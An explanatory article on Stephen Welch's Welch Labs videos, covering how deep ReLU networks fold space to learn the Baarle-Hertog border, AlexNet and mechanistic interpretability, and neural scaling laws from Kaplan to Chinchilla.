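# Welch Labs: Stephen Welch's video explanations of AI, their recurring themes and their influence

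## How Stephen Welch explains a neural network: the Baarle-Hertog border video

Welch Labs is a YouTube channel on which Stephen Welch, an engineer with degrees from Georgia Tech and UC Berkeley, explains mathematics, science and machine learning. It began in 2014 with *Neural Networks Demystified*, a series about the kind of program behind nearly all current AI. Welch had needed neural networks for a startup building a tool for guitar players. In SuperDataScience's *Building Machine Autonomy With Neural Networks* (2019), a podcast interview, he recalled that learning them took him a whole summer because there was so little material for an engineer without a computer-science background. He ended up writing his own small library in the programming language Python. Then he set out to explain neural networks in the production style of MinutePhysics, a physics channel he loved. In The Aperiodical's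 *-e^iπ to Watch*, a 2025 interview on a mathematics site, he again gave frustration with the existing material as his motive.

Welch's typical video, as he described it, runs about 20 minutes and answers one question, the clearest and most compelling he can find. An overhead camera films his hands as he draws on paper. He alternates this footage with digital animations, many of them made in manim, the Python library that 3Blue1Brown's creator wrote for his own mathematics videos. Welch also spends a great deal of time on research, much of it into the history of an idea. He said in SuperDataScience's *Big Global Problems Worth Solving with Machine Learning* (2021) that he still wants to tell a good story, however technical the content.

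Welch Labs' *Why Deep Learning Works Unreasonably Well* (August 2025) is a good example of Welch's approach because it builds a neural network from almost nothing. The 34-minute video is the last in a three-part series, *How Models Learn*. It examines why a network becomes so much more capable when its parts are stacked in layers ("deep") rather than placed side by side ("wide").

### Folding a map

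Baarle-Hertog is a Belgian municipality made up of scattered parcels inside the Netherlands, some of which have Dutch land inside them. Welch calls its border the most complex in the world. His networks take the coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$ of a point on the map and classify it as in Belgium or the Netherlands. Because there are only two inputs, he can draw everything a network computes as a surface above the map.

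The basic unit is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a learned number, a weight, adds the results, and then adds one more learned number, the bias:

$$h = m_1x_1 + m_2x_2 + b$$

$h$ is a tilted plane when plotted as a height above the map. The weights set how steep the plane is in each direction, and the bias moves it up or down. A layer is a group of neurons that all take their inputs from the previous group.

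One layer is enough for some maps. In Welch Labs' *The F=ma of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the second part of the series, a single layer learns to tell Madrid, Paris, Berlin and Barcelona apart by their coordinates. Each city has one neuron, which defines a plane, and the network's output at any point is the city whose plane is highest there. This method fails for Baarle-Hertog because the two countries' planes meet in a straight line, and no straight line separates the Belgian parcels from the Dutch land around them.

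Adding a second layer does not help by itself. Suppose an output neuron takes in the heights $h_1$ and $h_2$ of two planes, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and bias $c$. Welch multiplies everything out, and the terms collect like this:

$$w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + c = (w_1m_{11} + w_2m_{21})\,x_1 + (w_1m_{12} + w_2m_{22})\,x_2 + (w_1b_1 + w_2b_2 + c)$$

Each bracket is a constant, so the result is another tilted plane. The two layers are therefore equivalent to one, and a hundred layers would be too.

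A small function between the layers prevents the collapse. Welch uses ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative values into zero and leaves the others unchanged. Geometrically, it flattens the part of a plane that lies below zero. The plane becomes a sheet with one straight crease, and the weights and bias determine where the crease runs. The next layer stretches each creased sheet by a weight, flips it over if the weight is negative, and adds the sheets together to form a surface of flat facets. One output neuron builds such a surface for the Netherlands and another for Belgium, and the learned border runs where the two surfaces cross.

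Welch follows a single Belgian point through the arithmetic. At coordinates (0.6, 0.4), two neurons in the first layer give −0.14 and −0.33. Both are negative, so ReLU turns them into zeros. The output neurons multiply those zeros by their weights, which leaves only their biases: 0.03 for Belgium and −0.89 for the Netherlands. Belgium's score is higher, so the network classifies the point correctly. The folded sheets show this same calculation for every point on the map at once.

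### 100,000 neurons against 130

Welch counts the output neurons as a layer, so what he calls a two-layer network has one layer of folding neurons and one of outputs. He trained such networks with 8 folding neurons, then 16, and kept doubling the number up to 1,024, at which point he could no longer draw all the facets. The border kept improving. He then tried 10,000 and 100,000 neurons, but even the largest network missed a couple of pieces of the town. A five-layer network with 130 neurons, arranged as four layers of 32 and two outputs, captured every part of Baarle-Hertog.

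Neuron counts exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a neuron in the wide layer has two inputs, while most neurons in the deep network have 32, each with its own weight. The wide network has 500,002 weights and biases and the deep one has 3,330, a ratio of about 150 to one, compared with almost 770 to one for neurons. The difference is still large and seems to conflict with a famous result.

George Cybenko proved the universal approximation theorem in 1989. Boston University's *Neural Networks I* lecture notes state its usual form, that a network with a single hidden layer (one between the inputs and the outputs) and enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded set to any desired accuracy. A town map is bounded, and although the country label is not continuous, because it jumps at the border, Welch points out that the theorem applies to the two continuous surfaces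 whose crossing line is the border. So a wide network exists that draws Baarle-Hertog as precisely as anyone likes.

The theorem establishes only that a suitable network exists, though people sometimes take it to mean that neural networks can learn anything. It doesn't give the number of neurons needed for a particular border, and 100,000 may be too few because, as Welch notes, a shallow network needs exponentially more neurons than a deep one for a broad class of functions. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights.

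Training starts from random weights, which put the creases in random places. The network classifies a point whose country is known, and a formula turns its error into a single number, the loss. Welch uses cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the right answer. In an example from the second video, the network gives the right answer a probability of 8.6%, so the loss is about 2.45. The loss would be zero if the network were certain and correct. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to compute the gradients, which are the rates at which the loss would change as each weight or bias increased. Gradient descent changes every weight and bias by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats.

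The network has three folding neurons and two outputs, with 17 weights and biases to adjust. In one run, the untrained network places a Belgian point in the Netherlands. Two of the largest gradients are for a weight and the bias of the third neuron. Both gradients are negative, so raising that weight and bias will lower the loss. The neuron's plane becomes flatter and higher, its crease slides to the right, and the border moves with it. After many such steps, the Belgian surface rises above the Dutch one over the middle of the town, and the border closes around that area.

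Welch also shows his first attempt to train this small network, which failed. The random starting weights had put the Dutch surface on top in the middle, where the Belgian one belonged. Gradient descent began to swap them, and the loss fell, but this pushed the crease off the map and left the whole town on the flattened side of a sheet. The output there is zero and stays zero under any small change of the weights, so the gradient is also zero and gradient descent could no longer adjust that sheet. This effectively left the network with one plane, and it drew a straight line through the town. The successful run showed that five neurons were enough for a good border, but training could not reach it from this starting point.

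Welch thinks the 100,000-neuron network is probably not getting stuck in quite the same way. He tried several training set-ups on the wide networks, but says it is hard to prove a negative, and that he would not be surprised if someone trained a two-layer network of 100,000 neurons, or 10,000, or fewer, to fit the town. He published his code and asked viewers to send him a solution. His experiment is good evidence that depth made this border much easier to learn with the methods he tried, but it doesn't show whether the wide network needed more neurons or only better training.

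### How folds multiply

Every neuron does the same folding and adding, so Welch uses a small network to show why depth helps. It has two layers of two neurons each, followed by the outputs. The first layer makes two creases, which divide the map into four regions. The second layer applies ReLU to surfaces that already have facets. A new crease appears wherever a facet passes through height zero, and it changes direction when it meets an old one. In his trained example, a single neuron in the second layer makes three separate creases, and the map ends up with ten regions. The same four folding neurons in a single wide layer make four straight creases and seven regions. Welch concedes that the wide network's border is not necessarily worse, but he is struck by how much more complex the deep network's tiling is.

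The picture of a network folding space has a source in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014), which describes a layer as folding its input so that separate places lie on top of one another. Anything the next layer does there applies to all those places at once, much as one cut through a folded sheet of paper leaves several holes. The next layer also folds the input again, so the number of copies can multiply with every layer.

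Welch turns this into a formula. With $d$ neurons in each layer, $i$ inputs and $K$ layers before the output, he gives the maximum number of regions as

$$\left(\frac{d}{i}+1\right)^{i(K-1)}\sum_{j=0}^{i}\binom{d}{j}$$

For a map, $i = 2$, and the sum is the largest number of pieces into which $d$ straight lines can cut a plane. The number of layers appears in the exponent of the other factor, so the total grows exponentially with depth. If 64 neurons sit in one layer, that exponent is zero and only the sum remains, which gives 1 + 64 + 2,016 = 2,081 regions. If the same neurons form four layers of 16, the formula gives $9^6 \times 137$, or about 72.8 million.

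Welch calls this figure a theoretical maximum, which is not quite right. Montúfar and colleagues proved that a nearly identical expression, without the "+1", is a lower bound on the maximum, so some choice of weights produces at least that many regions, in this case 35.9 million. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) gives an upper bound, which is about 352 million for four layers of 16. For very small networks, Welch's formula gives more regions than are possible.

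| Folding neurons | Regions in Welch's trained network | Welch's formula | Ceiling from Serra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 4 | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| Two layers of 2 | 10 | 16 | 11 |
| One layer of 8 | 19 | 37 | 37 |
| Two layers of 8 | 102 | 925 | 1,369 |
| One layer of 64 | not counted | 2,081 | 2,081 |
| Four layers of 16 | not counted | 72.8 million | 352 million |

The correction barely weakens the argument for large networks, since even 35.9 million regions is some 17,000 times 2,081. It matters more for the small examples. Four folding neurons can make at most 11 regions in either arrangement, so the difference between ten and seven reflects how training turned out rather than greater capacity. The 102 regions from two layers of 8 neurons are also fewer than the 137 that one layer of 16 could in principle make.

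Welch warns that the bounds are "very loose" and that the number of regions in real networks does not usually grow exponentially as layers are added. Hanin and Rolnick showed in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) that in a network with one input and random starting weights, the average number of regions is proportional to the number of neurons, however those neurons are arranged. When weights do produce close to the exponential maximum, a small random change to them destroys most of the regions. In their experiments, the counts stayed far below exponential even after training.

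So the formula gives a reason why a deep network could do better, but it cannot explain why this one did. The training animations explain that more persuasively. As the deeper networks learn, tiny facets gather along the edges of the Belgian parcels, where the detail is. The location of the regions seems to matter more than their number. In the network with two layers of 8 neurons, a couple of neurons in the second layer contribute nothing, because they output zero over the entire map.

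The example also favors deep networks. Serra and colleagues proved that when a network has at least as many inputs as neurons, a single wide layer can produce more regions than the same number of neurons split across several layers. A map has only two inputs, so a network would need two neurons or fewer to meet that condition.

### The picture he took back

Near the end of the video, Welch says that most of the methods he taught in *Neural Networks Demystified* are unchanged. But he says the mental picture of gradient descent he presented there "really doesn't hold up" in the very high-dimensional spaces of modern models.

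In that picture, a hiker walks downhill across ground where position stands for the values of two weights and altitude stands for the loss. A hiker who only goes down can get stuck in a local minimum, a hollow lower than everything around it but higher than the deepest valley. Welch Labs' *The Misconception that Almost Stopped AI* (2025), the first part of the series, tells how Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, at first dismissed gradient descent for this reason. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, described to Plus Magazine the same old fear that the algorithm would always get stuck in a poor solution.

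Welch tests the picture on Llama 3.2, a Meta language model with 1.2 billion weights and biases. Nobody can draw a landscape with 1.2 billion dimensions, so he plots the loss along two random directions, which gives a slice with hills, cliffs and valleys. Then he trains the model on the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". The plotted landscape changes shape with each step, and the model, instead of moving down a slope, ends up in a deep valley that opens at its position. Welch calls this a wormhole. It appears because the plot shows only two dimensions, while each training step moves through all 1.2 billion. In a commentary on the series, *The Best Things I Have Found on the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Neural Networks* (2025), the economist Brad DeLong mentions that in a space with millions of dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly at right angles. This helps explain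 the effect, because a training step is then nearly perpendicular to a randomly chosen slice, and the good solution, though close by, lies outside it.

Having so many directions also makes local minima less of a threat. Gradient descent would get stuck in one only if it were stuck "in every dimension at once", a line from the video that changed how the blogger Sharda pictured training. Suppose a coin toss decided, for each weight, whether the loss curved up or down at a flat spot in the landscape. The chance that it curved up in every direction would be one in four with two weights, about one in a million with 20, and practically nil with 1.2 billion. Real weights don't behave like independent coin tosses, so this is an intuition rather than a proof.

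Research from a decade earlier suggests the same. In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin and colleagues (2014) drew on statistical physics, random matrix theory and experiments to argue that the main obstacle in high dimensions is the saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. A saddle point always has a way down, but it is surrounded by plateaus of high loss, where gradient descent can slow so much that it seems to have reached a local minimum. Welch says that practitioners typically stop training when performance stops improving, so a plateau is one possible reason his 100,000 neurons missed pieces of Baarle-Hertog, though the video doesn't test this.

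## The AlexNet video and the claim that AI is not understood

Welch Labs' *The moment we stopped understanding AI [AlexNet]* (2024) is about AlexNet, an image classifier that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto in 2012. Welch drew everything that the border networks compute, but AlexNet has about 60 million weights and biases and is far too large for him to do the same.

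The 18-minute video begins with ChatGPT, which turns text into lists of numbers, passes them through repeated blocks of matrix multiplication and produces the next fragment of text. Welch then goes back to AlexNet, whose blocks do similar arithmetic on photographs. With AlexNet he can show pictures of some of what the network has learned, which is much harder to do with a text model.

### From pixels to 4,096 numbers

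AlexNet gives a photograph a probability for each of 1,000 labels, such as "hot dog" or "aircraft carrier". The photograph enters as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. The first layer has 96 filters, which Welch calls kernels. Each is a block of 11 × 11 × 3 learned weights that slides across the image. At each position $(p, q)$, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the results:

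$$a(p,q)=\sum_{i,j,c} w_{ijc}\,x_{p+i,\;q+j,\;c}+b$$

This is the neuron from the border video, except that it applies the same weights to every part of the image. The sum is high where the image resembles the filter. The sums, plotted after ReLU, form a new image called an activation map, which is bright wherever the filter's pattern occurs.

The filters start out random, but after training, those in the first layer show edges at various angles and blobs of color. Deeper filters are harder to display because a filter in the second layer works on 96 channels, one for each map from the first layer, instead of three colors. Welch therefore shows their activation maps and synthetic images. A program makes each synthetic image by starting from random pixels and changing them step by step to increase a chosen activation, much as training changes the weights to reduce the loss.

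In the deeper layers, one activation map responds strongly to faces, although "face" is not among the 1,000 labels. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter et al., 2019) gives a likely reason, based on a related network. Few labels in ImageNet, the photograph collection used for training, describe people, but people appear in many of the pictures. Detectors for people counted as evidence for labels such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie".

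AlexNet has five layers of filters, followed by two layers of 4,096 neurons each and then the output. The second-to-last layer turns every photograph into 4,096 numbers, which Welch treats as the coordinates of a point. Photographs of elephants lie close together in this space even when their pixels have little in common. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton published the first-layer filters and examples of such neighbors in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). The face detectors and synthetic images came from later research.

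### The map on the poster

Welch uses an activation atlas, a flat map of a space whose thousands of dimensions nobody can look at directly. Carter and colleagues made theirs by running a million ImageNet photographs through a network and recording one layer's activations for a random patch of each. Each patch's activations were a point in a space of several hundred dimensions. An algorithm laid the points out on a plane, keeping similar ones close together. The researchers then divided the plane into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and made a synthetic image from each average. In one atlas, animal heads give way to fur, then legs, then bare ground, beaches and open water. Welch follows a similar path from zebras to tigers to leopards.

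Welch also sells atlases as posters. The links to them contain the names "mixed4c" and "mixed5b", which are layers of InceptionV1, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2014. The posters therefore show how a successor to AlexNet arranges images, which a viewer of the AlexNet video could easily miss.

Carter and colleagues warn that the smooth paths in an atlas come from flattening the space, and that they don't necessarily know what happens along those paths in the original space. An atlas also covers only the kinds of images used to make it.

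### An old idea with more computing power

In the ImageNet competition, a program could make five guesses about each photograph. AlexNet's five guesses missed the right label about 15% of the time. Conventional methods, which relied on features that experts designed by hand, missed it about 26% of the time, according to Manning's book chapter *The AlexNet Moment*.

Welch explains this jump by comparing AlexNet with LeNet-5, which Yann LeCun trained in the 1990s to recognize handwritten digits. Like AlexNet, LeNet-5 slid learned filters over images and learned by backpropagation. But it had only about 60,000 weights and biases, and LeCun had roughly a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Since the ideas were so similar, Welch attributes most of the difference to scale. By his figures, ChatGPT has over a trillion weights and biases, more than 10,000 times as many as AlexNet.

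The comparison is a little like an experiment, but several other things changed between the two networks. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, gives as much weight to the data as to the computing power. Fei-Fei Li's team at Stanford paid online gig workers to label ImageNet, which was several orders of magnitude larger than any earlier image collection. Krizhevsky then spent a year adjusting and retraining the network on two graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. A commenter who worked on neural networks in the late 1990s disputes that computing power was the main obstacle. He blames the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that networks used then in place of AlexNet's ReLU. Its slope is never more than a quarter, and backpropagation multiplies these slopes layer by layer, so the gradients in the early layers of a deep network shrink to almost nothing.

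AlexNet was not the first success of its kind either. In 2011 DanNet, a Swiss network that also ran on graphics chips, won four image-recognition contests. Those contests used smaller datasets, and Hsu writes that the results did not change the field.

Welch Labs' *ChatGPT is made from 100 million of these [The Perceptron]* (2025) relies more on history, using each failure to explain the need for the next part of a neural network. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1957 was a single neuron that output one if its weighted sum reached a threshold and zero otherwise. His training rule was certain to find suitable weights if any existed, but for some simple tasks none did. For example, a single neuron cannot output one only when exactly one of its two inputs is on, because no straight line separates those cases from the others.

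More layers would solve that problem, but nobody had a good way to train them. Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff worked out gradient descent for a single neuron on a Friday afternoon in 1959 and had a working circuit by Sunday evening. Their method could not train earlier layers because each neuron's output was a step function, which has zero slope on both sides of the threshold. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams replaced the step with the sigmoid, which slopes everywhere, so backpropagation could train every layer. Following this history shows viewers why the function between layers needs a slope.

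It also simplifies what happened. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, others had found the basic idea of backpropagation earlier, and the 1986 paper popularized it. So for part of those 27 years, the method existed but few people used it.

The "100 million" in the title is a rough estimate. In his technical notes, Welch counts 10.6 million neurons in GPT-3, then multiplies by ten because GPT-4 reportedly has ten times as many weights. That works if the extra weights belong to additional neurons of the same size. If the layers also became wider, each neuron would have more weights, and the total would be lower.

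Welch has used history this way on other subjects. Welch Labs' *How the Bizarre Path of Mars Reshaped Astronomy [Kepler's Laws Part 1]* (2024) follows Johannes Kepler through 70 rounds of calculation to a model of Mars's orbit that was wrong even though it matched the observations to within two arcminutes. Welch told SuperDataScience that his self-driving series goes back to Dean Pomerleau's work on neural-network driving at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s and explains why a car that relies on one large network is hard to test.

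### Did anyone stop understanding?

This history helps explain why AlexNet succeeded in 2012, but not what its 60 million trained numbers do. Whether the video's title is right depends on what "understanding" means.

AlexNet's training procedure is known. The Computer History Museum published the source code in 2025, and anyone who trains a copy can print out every weight, but it is much less clear what those weights compute together. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah, who led much of the early work on interpretability, compares a trained network to a compiled program. A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into a long string of machine instructions. Training produces something like the machine instructions directly, and researchers have to work out the equivalent of the missing source code.

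Predicting what a network will do does not always require a correct explanation. Kepler's failed model of Mars's orbit still made very good predictions. But looking inside a network can help people make predictions that they couldn't make from its test scores. Carter and colleagues used their atlas to see why adding a picture of a baseball to a photograph can switch InceptionV1's answer from "gray whale" to "great white shark".

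One commenter objected to the video's title. He argued that the hand-built vision systems before AlexNet were no easier to understand and mostly failed for reasons that were hard to find. He added that the video itself shows that understanding has grown since 2012.

He is right about the growth. Carter and colleagues wrote in 2019 that researchers had historically understood little of what happens in a network's hidden layers beyond the first. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* sorts the neurons there into groups that detect curves, circles, eyes and very small heads. Olah and his colleagues also worked out how the curve detectors' weights assemble a curve from smaller pieces, then wrote weights by hand that did the same job.

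His point about the older systems is only partly right. Somebody had chosen each hand-designed feature for a reason and could say what it measured, while nobody could say what a new filter deep inside AlexNet measured. But knowing the purpose of every step doesn't explain why a system misidentifies a particular photograph.

The date in the title is also doubtful, because people relied on learned networks well before 2012. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) described a check-reading system that used them and was already processing several million checks a day. AlexNet led many more researchers to choose this kind of program. Hsu writes that almost none of the leading computer-vision papers used neural networks before it and almost all did afterwards. The title works better as a description of that choice than as a claim that people lost knowledge.

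Researchers still don't fully understand even image networks. InceptionV1 splits some of its layers into parallel branches, and similar features tend to gather in the same branch. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, found examples in several later layers but still called the phenomenon in those layers an enigma, 11 years after the network won the ImageNet competition.

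### Dark matter

AlexNet makes language models seem easier to interpret than they are. Many neurons in an image network respond to one recognizable thing, such as a car or a face, but a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated ideas. Welch Labs' *The Dark Matter of AI [Mechanistic Interpretability]* (2024) discusses this problem.

The leading explanation is superposition. A model may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that involves many neurons. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, but Olah describes small test networks that packed five features into two dimensions. This works when each feature is rarely present, because two features then seldom interfere. A layer with thousands of dimensions has room for far more features.

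Sparse autoencoders try to separate the features again. An autoencoder is a small extra network that takes a layer's activations $x$, turns them into a much longer list of feature values $f$, and uses that list to rebuild the activations as $\hat{x}$:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x+b_1),\qquad \hat{x}=W_2f+b_2$$

In a common version, training lowers the following loss:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

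The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes large feature values, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to name what those texts have in common.

Researchers can test a feature's name by holding the feature at a high value while the model runs. The AlexNet video includes the best-known case, in which Anthropic's researchers raised the value of a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature affects behavior, though it doesn't prove that "Golden Gate Bridge" describes everything the feature does.

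Olah uses "dark matter" to mean the features that researchers believe a model contains but have not managed to extract. Google DeepMind has released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its Gemma models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have extracted millions of features from their own models. But the reconstructions are still imperfect. A model usually performs worse when researchers replace $x$ with the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, so the autoencoder must leave out some information that the model uses.

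### A network that adds like a clock

A year later, in *The most complex model we actually understand* (2025), Welch turned to a much smaller network that learns modular addition. In this case, that means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 8 comes after 7.

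There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network trains on only some of them. It soon answers those correctly but fails on the others, so it has apparently memorized its examples. Much later in training, it begins to get the unseen sums right. Researchers call this delayed learning "grokking". A team at OpenAI is said to have discovered it in 2021 because someone left a model running during a vacation. Welch tells the story, but he writes in his notes to the video that he could not reach the team to ask about it.

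Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what such a network had learned. Addition on a clock is also modular, since five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network turns each number into an angle, as if it were a position on a dial, and computes the sine and cosine. It then combines them according to an identity from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(kx)\cos(ky)-\sin(kx)\sin(ky)=\cos\big(k(x+y)\big)$$

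In Welch's network, one value of $k$ is $8\pi/113$. Adding 113 to a number then turns the dial exactly four times, so 120 and 7 end up at the same position and the network doesn't need a separate step to find the remainder. The network uses several values of $k$ at once, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

Experiments also suggest that the network uses the trigonometric method. In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda reports that removing the parts this method needs severely damaged performance, while removing everything else slightly improved it. His team also tracked the loss during training with the key frequencies removed, and found that the method was forming long before the network got better at unseen sums. The network first memorized answers, then built the method while still relying on them, and finally discarded them.

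Even here, some details are unsettled. Nanda's team thought the products of cosines came mainly from the network's ReLU neurons. Welch ran his own experiments and found more evidence that they came from the attention block, the part that combines information from different inputs. Reviewing his own *A mechanistic interpretability analysis of grokking*, Nanda acknowledges that his team did not fully understand every detail of the model.

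It is also an unusually favorable case. Google's PAIR research group found that grokking goes away when the model's size, the amount of data or certain training settings change. *An interactive introduction to grokking and mechanistic interpretability* describes modular addition with a one-layer network as about as simple as a problem can get, and expresses doubt that larger models can be explained as clearly.

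Welch's last example is a study by Anthropic researchers of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, decides where to break a line in fixed-width text. They found that the model's activations record the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions. An attention block rotates the curve so that the model can compare the count with the line's width. The study does explain something a large model does, but it covers only one narrow skill.

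Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that recent breakthroughs put interpretability on the right track, but that AI as a whole is further ahead and advancing very quickly. This is still true in 2026. Researchers can identify many features in large models and explain a few mechanisms, but nobody has explained a whole large model as thoroughly as Nanda's team explained its modular addition model. Olah warns that until researchers understand superposition, a model could always suddenly behave unexpectedly.

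## The scaling video and the line that AI cannot cross

Researchers can predict quite well how far a large language model's loss will fall if they train it with more computing power, even though nobody can fully explain how the model works. Welch Labs' *AI can't cross this line and we don't know why* (2024) is about the pattern behind those predictions.

### How to read the plot

The video starts with a plot of loss against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. It is based on *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a study done mostly at OpenAI. The researchers trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one.

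Each model traces one curve, which falls quickly and then flattens. A larger model needs more operations for every training step, so it flattens later, but at a lower loss. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the curves with

$$L(N,S)=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.077}+\left(\frac{S_c}{S}\right)^{0.76}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $S$ is the number of training steps, and $N_c$ and $S_c$ are constants. The second term shrinks as training continues. The first depends only on the model's size and sets the level at which its curve flattens.

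The lower edge of all the curves is the compute-efficient frontier, the lowest loss that any of these models reached with a given amount of compute. Each model is on the frontier when its loss is still about 10% above its final level. Beyond that point, a larger model would reach a lower loss with the same compute.

No model in the family can cross this line, because the line follows the family's lowest losses. The surprise is its shape. On logarithmic axes it is nearly straight across eight orders of magnitude of compute, so researchers can extend it to models that nobody has trained yet. A straight line on such axes is a power law:

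$$L(C)=\left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes $2^{1/0.05}=2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much compute. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* estimates that training compute grows about fourfold a year, and at that rate a millionfold increase takes ten years.

The result is sensitive to the exponent. A line fitted directly to the plotted runs has an exponent of 0.057, at which halving the loss would take about 190,000 times as much compute. Kaplan and colleagues recommend 0.050 for predictions because it corrects for an inefficiency in how they trained the models.

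Welch treats GPT-3, which OpenAI released later in 2020, as a successful test of the trend. Its training took about 3,640 petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second. For that much compute, the formula gives a loss of about 1.76, equivalent to giving the correct next token a probability of about 17%.

### Why the line has to bend

Text is partly unpredictable. Welch's example is a sentence that begins "A neural network is a", which could reasonably continue in many ways. Even a perfect model would spread its probability over several continuations, so its loss could not be zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their line would have to level off, but saw no sign of this in their data.

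Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated where it would. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted the formula

$$L(N,D)=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is their estimate of the loss that remains because text is unpredictable. The other two terms are the costs of having a limited model and limited data.

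This changes how much compute it takes to halve the loss. If developers divide compute well between model size and data, the two shrinking terms together fall in proportion to $C^{-0.154}$, so about 90 times as much compute halves them. But no amount of compute can halve the total loss once it is below 3.38, twice the constant. The millionfold figure therefore holds only where the 2020 line is still straight.

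The study also changed how developers divide compute between model size and training data. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2.

Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps in gradient descent. Developers usually reduce it toward the end of training, which lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, so a loss measured partway through was higher than it would have been if the schedule had ended there. They also relied on smaller models, which are an imperfect guide to large ones because the frontier curves slightly.

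Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Their formula shows why they expected it to do better:

| Model | Weights and biases | Training tokens | Cost of limited size | Cost of limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
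| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. It was also a quarter of Gopher's size, so it took less compute to run.

More data also eased a problem that Kaplan and colleagues found in their own results. Beyond roughly 10,000 petaflop-days, their compute law predicted a lower loss than their data law allowed, because they recommended adding text so slowly as compute grew. They speculated that models might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text. If data grows as fast as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, the losses predicted by the two laws fall at almost the same rate and the conflict largely disappears.

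### Is it a law of nature?

Welch asks whether researchers have found an "ideal gas law for AI" or only a by-product of how people currently build neural networks. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its individual molecules. Kaplan and colleagues made the same comparison because a model's loss depended little on its internal design. Depth, which made a big difference to the map of Baarle-Hertog, hardly mattered here. A model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48.

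Physicists can derive the gas law from the motion of molecules, but Kaplan and colleagues had no such derivation for their scaling laws and called the relations with model size and compute "especially mysterious".

Welch presents a possible explanation from *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020). A photograph contains thousands of pixel values, but most combinations of values look like noise. Real photographs may therefore lie on a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. The same could be true of text once a network has turned it into numbers.

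The theory builds on the facets from the border video. A ReLU network approximates a smooth function with flat pieces. Suppose that $N$ weights provide about $N$ pieces to cover a surface of $d$ dimensions. The width $s$ of each piece is then proportional to $N^{-1/d}$. A flat piece misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to $s^2$, and the loss grows with the square of that error:

$$L\propto s^4\propto N^{-4/d}$$

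Halving the width of the pieces takes four times as many weights on a two-dimensional map, but $2^{53}$ times as many, about nine quadrillion, in 53 dimensions. This would explain why language models improve so slowly with size, and why different designs trained on the same data improve at similar rates. A deep network can have far more than $N$ facets, as the region counts for the border networks showed, but Sharma and Kaplan argue that it cannot adjust them all independently.

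They tested the theory by training networks to imitate other networks with random weights, which let them control the number of dimensions. They estimated $d$ from the distances between neighboring points in each trained network's last hidden layer. The measured exponents were very close to $4/d$. The theory also worked well for small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, though the trends on three other image collections were less clear.

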